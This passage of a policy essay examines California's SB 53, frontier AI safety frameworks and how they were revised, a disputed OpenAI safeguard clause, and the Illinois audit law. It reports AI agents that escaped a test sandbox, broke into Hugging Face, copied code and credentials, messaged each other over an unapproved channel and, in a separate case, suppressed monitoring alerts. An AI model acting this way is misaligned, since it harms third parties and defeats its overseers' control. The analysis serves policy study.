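| Anthropic on thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Tiers for cyberattacks, all four weapon types, sabotage and loss of control, and manipulation |
| Anthropic on outside review | Compulsory in narrow circumstances, plus a yearly check of procedures | SB 53 requires only a description of its approach |
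| OpenAI on pausing | Sufficient safeguards before releasing a model with "High" capability, and during development at "Critical" | A model "is not deployed" if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |
| OpenAI on thresholds | "High" and "Critical" levels | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control; manipulation still "exploratory" |
| OpenAI on outside review | At its discretion | It "may" seek outside input |

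OpenAI's rule against deployment is the firmest promise in the table that a court could enforce. But OpenAI decides whether a risk is acceptable through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and it does not assign specific safeguards to each tier. The Attorney General would find it very hard to prove that this judgement was wrong. He would have a much easier case if OpenAI's own staff had concluded that the risk was too high and the company had released the model anyway. OpenAI promises to document why it considers each model's risks acceptable, so a case could depend on those records.

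OpenAI could hardly break its promise on outside review, because it uses the word "may". Its voluntary policy is no stronger on this point. Zhu found that OpenAI had once promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" but kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation in its 2025 revision. OpenAI's list of twelve changes did not mention this.

The two OpenAI documents are not completely separate. OpenAI writes that they "together describe" its practices and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it approves releases. A lawyer could argue that this makes the appendix part of the legal document, though no court has considered the question.

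OpenAI published its legal document almost five months after SB 53 began to require one. Neither the document nor the announcement identifies the framework that applied under the law in the meantime. It was most likely the Preparedness Framework, the only one that METR listed for OpenAI in December 2025. If so, its more detailed promises were legally enforceable from January and became mostly voluntary in May. Whether they were enforceable matters because critics accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework during those months.

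Anthropic's legal document changed as well. Zhu counts four versions, with updates on 2 March, 8 June and 24 July 2026. Anthropic lists the changes at the end of the document, as it promises there to do, but it has removed the three earlier versions from its website, so outsiders cannot check the list. At least one change widened the document's scope. The July version covers harmful manipulation, a risk that the December version did not cover and that the European code requires signatories to assess.

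SB 53 did prevent Anthropic from entirely dropping its coverage of nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic removed both from its voluntary policy without explanation, as Williams and Freund noted, but it could not remove them from its legal document because the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes them. The July summary still lists both. Anthropic has to keep describing how it handles these risks, although it decides how much to do about them.

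Research by AI on AI shows the opposite pattern, because neither Anthropic's summary of its legal document nor SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mentions it. Anthropic was therefore free to redefine its threshold three times in 2026:

- In February it set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one.
- In April it specified that this meant progress in AI capabilities overall, and not the productivity of researchers.
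- By July the threshold required either models that could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of progress that AI had plausibly caused. Anthropic added that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

These changes may be sensible, since Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and has found this hard to define. But the threshold also determines when a model is "highly capable", and so when Anthropic must commission a full outside review. A company that redefines the threshold can postpone that review without changing its promise to hold one.

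### Google DeepMind's missing number

Google DeepMind weakened its framework before SB 53 applied to anyone. In September 2025, a week before Newsom signed the bill, it published version 3.0 and announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. The previous version set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research at progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 kept "substantially accelerating" but removed the factor of two and replaced the dates with "historical rates".

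Without the number, outsiders can no longer argue that progress has doubled and so crossed the threshold. Stelling and colleagues give a general reason to worry about such changes, which is that explicit limits on risk make later weakening visible. But Google DeepMind also strengthened its commitments by adding harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks, which most of its rivals had not done.

Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. He recorded whether each commitment became stronger or weaker, and whether someone reading only the developer's own account of the revision would learn of the change and its direction. The table shows his results for the leading companies and Meta.

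| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Changes not clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, second framework (2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |

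Google DeepMind's next revision, after the law took effect, strengthened more commitments than it weakened and was the most clearly explained of the eight revisions that developers explained at all. Anthropic's rewrite of the same year is evidence against crediting the law for this. Across the eight revisions, developers failed to announce 60% of changes clearly before 2026 and 67% afterwards. Three revisions before and five after are too few to show that the law made matters worse, but there is no sign of improvement.

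Developers also failed to clearly announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, since the people who write these summaries may prefer to describe what they have built.

Versions of Anthropic's Claude did much of the coding for these counts under Zhu's direction, and no second person coded the texts independently. The models' coding often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in general terms. If a general mention counts as an announcement, the overall share of unannounced changes falls from 64% to 30%. The count also gives every change the same weight, so ending the pledge to pause counts the same as a minor edit. It is therefore a better measure of how completely companies explain their revisions than of whether their models became less safe.

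Anthropic has been praised for its openness, and it explained at length why it had dropped the pledge to pause. But its explanation did not mention 27 of its 86 changes, even in general terms. One of these removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Another moved its promises about security audits into its legal document, which may have strengthened them, because the Attorney General can enforce them there.

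Anthropic was still more open about this revision than about one it made a year earlier. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before building models at the level below. Obsolete reported that Anthropic's public page on the policy's history did not highlight this change, although a marked-up copy linked from the page discussed it. Anthropic has published marked-up copies of most of its recent revisions, but not of version 3.0, by far the largest. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a marked-up copy would be hard to read, but a list of changed commitments would have served the same purpose.

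### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Williams and Freund trace how the escape clause in Anthropic's old pledge became much broader. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without "equivalent" protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to act.

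Other leaders had similar clauses. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming that the risks had changed and announcing the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind wrote that its use of its safety measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure risk against their competitors, standards could fall across the industry. If one company releases a slightly more dangerous model, its rivals can treat that level of risk as normal and release models that are slightly more dangerous still.

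Version 3.0 reverses Anthropic's clause. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if its competitors' safeguards fell short. Now it starts from a lower level and raises it if competitors' safeguards are strong. The two rules could lead to much the same result if Anthropic knew exactly what its competitors were doing, but it admits that "in many cases" it will not have enough information. When it is unsure, the new rule does not require the strong safeguards that the old one left in place.

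The new condition is also hard to meet, because it applies to all competitors that have or will soon have a highly capable model. Suppose that there are four, and that Anthropic has an 80% chance of finding strong evidence of good safety at each. If these chances are independent, the probability of finding it at all four is

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

A fifth competitor with a 10% chance would lower the combined chance to about 4%. In practice, whether the commitment applies depends on the least transparent company. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any single competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar, but it does not promise to delay a model to do so.

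A legal floor for competitors would weaken the case for using such clauses, but it wouldn't remove the excuse completely unless it matched the leader's own level. In the earlier example of firms at 8, 7 and 3 with a floor of 6, the leader could still complain that a rival at 6 lacked equivalent safeguards, but it couldn't use that complaint to go below 6 itself. SB 53 doesn't set a level, so a rival can obey it and still give the leader grounds to relax.

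The law might also help by giving companies better information about one another. Anthropic needs strong evidence that its competitors can contain catastrophic risks, and it could look for this in their published frameworks and transparency reports. But xAI's July model card gives a "sub-threshold" rating without stating a threshold, which would hardly count as strong evidence. Companies send more detailed evidence to regulators in confidence, as summaries of internal risks in California and full model reports in Europe, so Anthropic cannot read what its rivals submit. A regulator could supply that evidence by assessing the submissions and announcing which companies met a common standard, but none currently does.

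On competitors, the law constrains OpenAI more than its voluntary policy does. OpenAI's legal document has no clause on competitors. If OpenAI relaxed a safeguard because a rival lacked one, and then judged the remaining risk unacceptable, releasing the model would violate the legal document even if the voluntary Preparedness Framework allowed it. OpenAI could avoid the violation by amending the document or by deciding that the risk was acceptable after all. But it would have to do so in writing, and it would risk a penalty if its records contradicted its public statements.

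Williams and Freund argued that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if collective action was really the problem. It has since done so. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes a proposal that would also require developers to test their models and publish summaries of the results. A government that could block deployments could stop a rival's release that would otherwise justify a leader in relaxing its own commitments, provided that the rival was under its jurisdiction.

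### Promises kept without a legal duty

Anthropic has kept some promises that no law required it to make. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying only on subjective judgements about the research threshold. It published the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By its own account, it also applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution when it could not tell from tests whether a model had crossed a threshold.

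Anthropic also kept the filters and other protections against chemical and biological misuse that it introduced in May 2025, and it committed in version 3.0 to maintain or improve them whatever its competitors do. But it weakened its promises about future models, which might need far more expensive protection.

In place of some of those promises, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it does not treat as binding. By April it had met two of them, launching several ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how better data retention could improve its safeguards. Both goals were modest compared with a pause, but readers could check whether Anthropic claimed to have met them.

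Anthropic's new Risk Reports voluntarily disclose more than California makes companies publish. Williams and Freund found the reports' contents broadly consistent with the summaries that SB 53 requires developers to send to the state in confidence. The reports still depend on the company's own assessment. In July, Anthropic also revised its rule that all staff with regular clearance must receive the full text, and now requires that at least 200 employees receive it. In the same revision, it promised to disclose publicly, in general terms, when it redacts a report.

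### Publication, honesty and the level of safety

The laws would treat a developer that hid the removal of a safeguard differently from one that announced it, though the public would face the same risk either way. If Anthropic removed its filters against biological misuse but still claimed in its Risk Reports that they were working, it would probably violate SB 53's ban on false statements, even though the reports are part of its voluntary policy. If it announced the removal and gave its reasons, California could act only if the legal document promised those filters and Anthropic had not yet amended it.

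California's law requires companies to publish their safety practices, be honest about them and discuss a set range of risks, but it lets them lower the level of safety. Europe's requirement that risk be acceptable could prevent this, if the AI Office is willing to reject a company's own criteria. Requiring honesty has some indirect effect on safety, because a company that would have to admit to weakening a safeguard may decide not to weaken it. But Anthropic publicly dropped its best-known promise and did not restore it after being criticized.

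Publishing a revised policy doesn't fully disclose what changed if the company explains the revisions only in general terms. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change to a commitment and state whether it made the commitment stronger or weaker. A company could comply by publishing a marked-up copy, as Anthropic already does for its smaller revisions. This would take very little work, and it would have revealed the missing factor of two in Google DeepMind's threshold on the day of the announcement, though it wouldn't have prevented Google DeepMind from removing it.

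## OpenAI: an alleged breach and an incident outside the law

SB 53 lets a company change its safety promises but requires it to keep them until it does. That duty constrains a company only if someone enforces it. California had two occasions to act in 2026, both involving OpenAI. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its framework required, and in July several OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during a test.

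### The clause

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, meaning it may remove the obstacles to large-scale hacking (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). OpenAI had no definitive proof that it could do this, but the model had passed the company's thresholds on all three hacking tests.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safeguards for a model rated High in cybersecurity include some "against misalignment" before "large-scale internal deployment". These protect OpenAI from a model with goals of its own, unlike the filters on a public product, which keep users from harming other people.

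According to the risk column, a hacking model needs these safeguards because it might get past the company's sandboxes (isolated test environments) and its monitoring. But OpenAI described this danger as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The list of safeguards doesn't mention autonomy, and the dispute is about whether the condition applies there too.

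### Two readings of one table

The Midas Project, the watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had given GPT-5.3-Codex the High label without putting the misalignment safeguards in place. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". The company had already added a note to the system card, calling its own wording "ambiguous" and explaining that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

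In the same document, OpenAI conceded that it checked what its models did inside the company only after the fact, and that this monitoring would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". So if the clause applied, OpenAI probably did not meet it. The Attorney General could show that the clause applied by proving either that the safeguards never depended on autonomy or that the model had autonomy, so OpenAI would need to win on both points.

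| | For the Midas Project | For OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards column | No mention of autonomy | Headed "guidelines", beside a risk that depends on autonomy |
| A second table in the framework | Calls for a misalignment report if a model is High in any tracked area | The entry is about long-range autonomy, under the heading "Potential response" |
| Signs of autonomy | OpenAI saw "improved long-horizon autonomy"; US government testers saw progress after tens of hours of work | The model solved none of an outside firm's multi-stage hacking scenarios |
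| Quality of the tests | OpenAI admitted that it had no "robust evaluations" of autonomy | SB 53 does not prescribe any |

The Midas Project's reading seems to fit the wording better than OpenAI's. Other entries in the safeguards column include conditions, such as "for external deployment", so OpenAI could easily have added one about autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, had described cybersecurity as "the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also found nothing ambiguous in the text. OpenAI's reading is not absurd, though, since people normally choose a safeguard to match the risk written next to it.

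OpenAI had time to correct the sentence. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) shows that by December the company was planning as if each new model could reach the High level, and linked the growing danger to models working longer on their own. An amendment with a short justification would have taken very little work. Instead, OpenAI promised to clarify the point in a future version. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, noted in September that the company had still not updated the framework.

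### What the Attorney General would have to prove

In AGORA's text of SB 53, the good-faith exception covers false statements but not the duty to follow the framework. A court that preferred the Midas Project's reading could therefore find a breach even if OpenAI had honestly misunderstood ambiguous wording in its own framework, though good faith would probably reduce the penalty.

The legislature told courts to interpret the act liberally, but OpenAI, not the legislature, wrote the disputed sentence. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but a safety framework is not a contract, and judges tend to be reluctant to punish anyone under an unclear rule. The state would also have to show that the Preparedness Framework was the document that legally applied to OpenAI in February. It probably was, since OpenAI argued in its defense about what the framework meant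 and did not claim that another document applied.

All this would take a lot of work, and the penalty would be at most $1 million if the court counted only one violation. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public case has followed.

OpenAI wrote the clause, explained what it had meant by it, chose the substitute tests for autonomy and judged that the model lacked autonomy. Outsiders can dispute each step, but only the Attorney General can take the dispute to court. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The legal document that OpenAI adopted in May does not attach specific safeguards to each level of danger, so nobody could make the same allegation under it.

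### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its most capable models could hack, and had switched off their usual safety filters to measure this accurately. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, but they escaped. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that the models had been told to hack, but not to leave the sandbox.

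Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. According to Not For Private Gain, around 700 AI agents took part and copied some of Hugging Face's private code. OpenAI's staff had noticed in May that agents meant to be isolated from one another were exchanging messages. In late June they connected suspicious activity to the hacking tests but advised that the tests did not need to be stopped. The company's monitors, which read a model's reasoning, were not running on these tests.

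The incident closely resembled the danger OpenAI had described alongside the disputed safeguards, that a model would hack its way past a sandbox. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, High in cybersecurity. Even so, the old clause would probably not have made the incident a breach of SB 53, because by July the clause was only in OpenAI's voluntary policy, and a test may not count as a "large-scale internal deployment".

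### Why it was not a reportable incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report. The break-in resembled three of them but seems to have lacked at least one element of each.

| Reportable event | What happened | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that causes death or injury | The agents took code and credentials | Any known theft of such weights; death or injury |
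| Harm from a catastrophic risk | A cyberattack without human oversight, by models that had escaped control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Loss of control | Death or injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The agents got around controls and used a channel that OpenAI had not approved | Clear deception; proof of a materially higher catastrophic risk |

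Stolen code counts towards the $1 billion because the law defines property to include intangible property, but a fall in the value of Hugging Face's shares would not count.

The fourth definition came closest to covering the incident. It excludes only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. The exclusion is therefore narrower than KQED suggests when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI could still argue that exploiting a software flaw is not deception. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state sided with OpenAI, taking the position that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold.

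The 15-day deadline for reports is also weak because it starts only when a developer discovers an incident. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly. A company that monitors its tests badly may never discover an incident, and so never have to report it. Even a report would have gone to a state office in confidence, so the public would have learned nothing through SB 53.

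Other incidents may fit the fourth definition better. According to the Attorney General's later complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. If a model did this by deceiving OpenAI outside a test, and in a way that showed an increased catastrophic risk, the company had to report it. Such reports are secret, so OpenAI may have filed one without the public knowing.

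### What Wiener said and what OpenAI asked for

Senator Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong. He had worked with Newsom to produce a bill that was "meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign", but he considered the work unfinished. By September, Pho reports, Wiener was saying the governor should have accepted his original proposal. These positions are compatible, because the strongest bill Newsom would sign was weaker than the one Wiener wanted.

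OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On 21 August 2026 it became the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It made two requests:

- Developers should have to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.
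- The law should require stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

The July break-in fits the first request almost exactly. The request does not require a death, an injury or a billion-dollar loss, and the word "could" would extend it to near misses. It would also address companies that discover nothing because they are not looking. But a duty to monitor does not by itself require a developer to tell the state what it finds, and neither request would raise the penalty.

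An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that the changes might also hinder OpenAI's competitors and help the company reassure regulators and investors. This is plausible, because OpenAI had to improve its monitoring after July anyway. The new rule would require little more of OpenAI but would constrain any rival that had not made the same improvements. Supporters say a floor should work this way, and OpenAI's self-interest does not make the rule a bad one. Constantin notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, which suggests that the problem was not confined to one company.

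A California bill usually takes effect the following January unless two-thirds of the legislature votes to treat it as urgent (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*), so amendments passed in 2027 would normally apply from 2028. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways of expanding incident reporting, and in December Attorney General Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks better (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

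### The enforcement record

By early December 2026, California had not publicly penalized any developer under SB 53 or based any lawsuit or formal inquiry on the act.

California did act against OpenAI over the break-in. Bonta opened an investigation and revealed in early October that he had subpoenaed the company, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. He sued on 16 November. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes claims that OpenAI is a public nuisance and that its safety promises are deceptive. The article does not mention SB 53. The state argues that OpenAI's poor security made the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company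 had identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

The remedies help explain Bonta's choice of law. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Under SB 53 he could seek a capped penalty, and the law doesn't limit his powers under other laws. If he wins on deception, a court will have held OpenAI to its safety promises under a law that would have applied without SB 53.

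Attorneys general in other states acted without a frontier AI law. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) published a letter to OpenAI from fifteen states, none of them among the three that have passed such laws. They relied on consumer-protection and privacy statutes, told OpenAI to preserve its records, and demanded that it stop testing its models' advanced hacking abilities until it could do so safely. The demand to stop testing shows a drawback of relying on general laws after an accident. Developers need these tests to find out whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, so a long halt could leave everyone less informed.

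### The arithmetic of a $1 million penalty

A company at SB 53's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in the maximum penalty for one violation in about seventeen and a half hours. A company with $10 billion in revenue takes in that amount in less than an hour, and Meta, with 2024 revenue of about $164 billion, in a little over three minutes.

Suppose that a company can skip a safeguard that would delay a release by a week, that the new model would bring in 10% of its revenue, and that the state penalises one breach in four. If *R* is annual revenue, releasing a week early is worth

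0.1 × *R* ÷ 52

and the expected fine under SB 53 is 0.25 × $1 million, or $250,000. The last column shows the same calculation for a fine of 3% of revenue, the rate in the EU's AI Act.

| Annual revenue | Gain from releasing a week early | Expected fine, SB 53 | Expected fine at 3% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $0.96 million | $0.25 million | $3.75 million |
| $10 billion | $19.2 million | $0.25 million | $75 million |
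| $164 billion | $315 million | $0.25 million | $1.23 billion |

Under SB 53, the smallest covered company would lose money by skipping the safeguard only if the chance of a penalty exceeded 96%. The larger two would not lose money even if a fine were certain. A percentage fine grows with the company, so it deters all three equally.

If a court counted each day of the week as a separate violation, the expected fine would rise to $1.75 million. That would deter the smallest company but would still be less than a tenth of the gain for a company with revenue of $10 billion.

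The assumptions are rough, and some of the revenue would arrive a week later anyway. The calculation also leaves out other reasons companies obey laws, including their lawyers' advice and their executives' dislike of being sued. But the fine itself can do little to constrain a large developer, so any effect SB 53 has must come mostly from something other than the fine.

### Enforcement by other people

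Employees are the most likely to know that a company has skipped a safeguard, and SB 53 gives some of them strong protection. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes critics' objections to late amendments that narrowed the group of employees covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects other staff.

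SB 53 protects employees who report concerns to California's Attorney General, federal authorities or people inside the company who can act on them, but not employees who talk to journalists. The fifteen attorneys general nonetheless drew on press reports that cited people familiar with OpenAI's practices, including an account of staff struggling to keep up with the data from simultaneous tests. Officials therefore learned from leaks that SB 53 does not protect. Employees may also have gone to California's Attorney General in confidence. From January 2027, he must publish an annual anonymised report on what they tell him.

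Reputation had more effect on OpenAI after the break-in than after the Midas Project's allegation. In February OpenAI defended its reading of the clause, but after July it published its findings, slowed some of its training and asked for a stricter law. By then it also faced investigators in several states, so bad publicity was not the only pressure on it. A break-in at another company is also easier for the public to understand than a missing condition in a table.

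Unlike most of its rivals, OpenAI has a safety committee with the power to halt releases. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured this when they allowed the company to restructure in 2025. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, later testified that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has dedicated staff. The agreement is with OpenAI alone, so it cannot set a minimum standard for xAI or Meta.

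Investors could press for safety too, because lawsuits and accidents threaten the value of their shares, and OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. But investors also gain from fast releases. This evidently worried the two attorneys general, since the restructuring agreements bar OpenAI's directors from considering shareholders' financial interests when they make decisions about safety.

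The best defense of SB 53 is that it has been in force for only eleven months. Investigations can take longer than that, and Bonta was still "beefing up" his office's expertise in February, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex would also have been a difficult first case, much harder than one over xAI's late model cards would be, because the clause is disputed and there is no accepted test of autonomy.

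## Illinois's audit rule and the proposals for one federal law

California has no regular check on whether developers keep their promises, so its Attorney General depends heavily on leaks, employees and press reports. Illinois added such a check in July 2026, with a law that will make the largest developers hire an independent auditor every year. Illinois copied most of the law from California but added the audits, which is evidence against lock-in, the claim that a rule copied from current practice becomes the most anyone may require. But that summer OpenAI and several members of Congress proposed writing similar rules into federal law and barring states from adding to them.

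### From California to New York to Illinois

In June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models and required audits. According to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the bill lost its audit requirement during months of negotiation that the industry heavily influenced. The version signed in late 2025 also lacks the ban and largely follows SB 53. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes this as New York aligning its bill with California's.

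California's minimum standard seems to have limited what New York required, at least for a while. SB 53 left New York free to ask for more, but anyone who wanted less could propose California's finished compromise. New York might have weakened the bill anyway, or passed nothing.

The final RAISE Act still goes beyond SB 53 in some places. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, goes further still. The table draws mainly on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and its last row draws on Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026).

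| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Highest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
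| Registration with the state | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Agency power to add detail | None over frameworks | Some, for the Department of Financial Services | No explicit power |

The three laws raise the minimum safety requirements for AI developers, but only California's is in force as of December 2026. The first Illinois audit reports may not appear until well into 2028.

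Illinois also copied California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Pritzker signed the law ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in that exposed this weakness. The shorter deadline would not have applied to the break-in, because it covers only incidents that meet the definition.

The higher penalty changes little for the largest companies. In the earlier example, a company with $10 billion in revenue gained $19.2 million by skipping a safeguard and releasing a model a week early. With a one-in-four chance of a penalty, the $3 million maximum would cost it only $750,000 on average.

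### What the auditors will check

The audits are the part of SB 315 most likely to change what companies do. An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's pay depend on the audit's result.

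The developer has to show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises, or forbid copying and note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains each material deviation, and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the responsible senior staff have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and must also send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

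Such an auditor would have been useful in several of the cases above. It could easily have listed xAI's late model cards as deviations. It could also have asked xAI for the share of restricted questions that Grok 4.20 answered, which is missing from the model's card. An auditor at OpenAI, with access to the company's internal records, would have had to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI could have disagreed, but the Attorney General would have had an expert opinion to start from.

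Few developers had promised anything similar. In the SaferAI study, Stelling and colleagues scored developers' commitments on outside audits, giving 90% to G42, 75% to Anthropic, 50% to OpenAI and 10% to several others. Anthropic's score was for reviews of whether it had followed its own procedures, and SB 315 requires much the same. Illinois therefore took something close to the best practice among the leading American developers and imposed it on companies that had promised almost nothing on audits. This sets a much higher minimum than requiring frameworks to cover a list of subjects that nearly all of them already covered.

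But the audit measures a company against its own promises. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped to shape the bill, told the Springfield Business Journal that a developer could promise four steps, take all four and get a clean report, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world." NYU Stern adds that an auditor can check little against a sentence such as "we may also solicit external expert input", because almost any conduct satisfies it.

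Audits may even make such sentences more attractive. In the earlier example, Firm A promised outside testing, missed it one time in ten and faced an average fine of $50,000 per release under SB 53, because the state won only half the cases. If an audit raises the state's chance to 0.9, and A has already had one penalty, the average fine becomes

0.1 × 0.9 × $3 million = $270,000.

Firm B, which promised only to "consider" outside testing, still expects to pay nothing. Unless a law also sets a minimum for what companies must promise, which SB 315 doesn't, enforcing their own promises more strictly gives them more reason to keep those promises vague.

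Suitable auditors may also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins, which advises companies on such laws, expects a shortage because traditional auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or sufficient independence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, worries more about incentives. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so he expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. Illinois can't easily prevent this, because SB 315 gives its agency no explicit power to license auditors or define an adequate audit. NYU Stern suggests that the agency publish guidance instead, though this would not be binding.

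### Why OpenAI and Anthropic backed it

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. Only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, and it passed the House unanimously.

The audit rule changed little for Anthropic, whose voluntary policy already included a yearly outside check of its procedures. The law would mainly oblige its rivals to pay for one too. The rule was a bigger change for OpenAI, whose voluntary policy leaves outside review to its own discretion. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 only a year earlier, but it stood to gain uniform rules across states. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee in April that matching laws in Illinois, California and New York could "create a de facto national direction of travel". Lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 20% of the country's population but 40% of its AI market, so a developer can hardly avoid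 them. One set of rules is cheaper to follow than three and easier to turn into a federal law.

TechNet, the trade group that had also opposed the quarterly summaries in SB 53, objected to the audits. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told legislators that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill on similar grounds. These groups represent many companies besides the two that endorsed the bill, including some that would have to change more to comply.

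NYU Stern calls this argument weak because companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and because demand for audits should lead to more auditors and better methods. I think the objection is stronger than that, but it applies to audits that judge whether a company's tests were good enough. That judgment is far more subjective than checking whether the company ran the tests it promised, which takes access and patience but often has a plain yes or no answer. Because SB 315 doesn't require auditors to judge the quality of the tests, it largely avoids the problem TechNet raises but accepts the one Wisor raises.

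### Newsom's order and what followed

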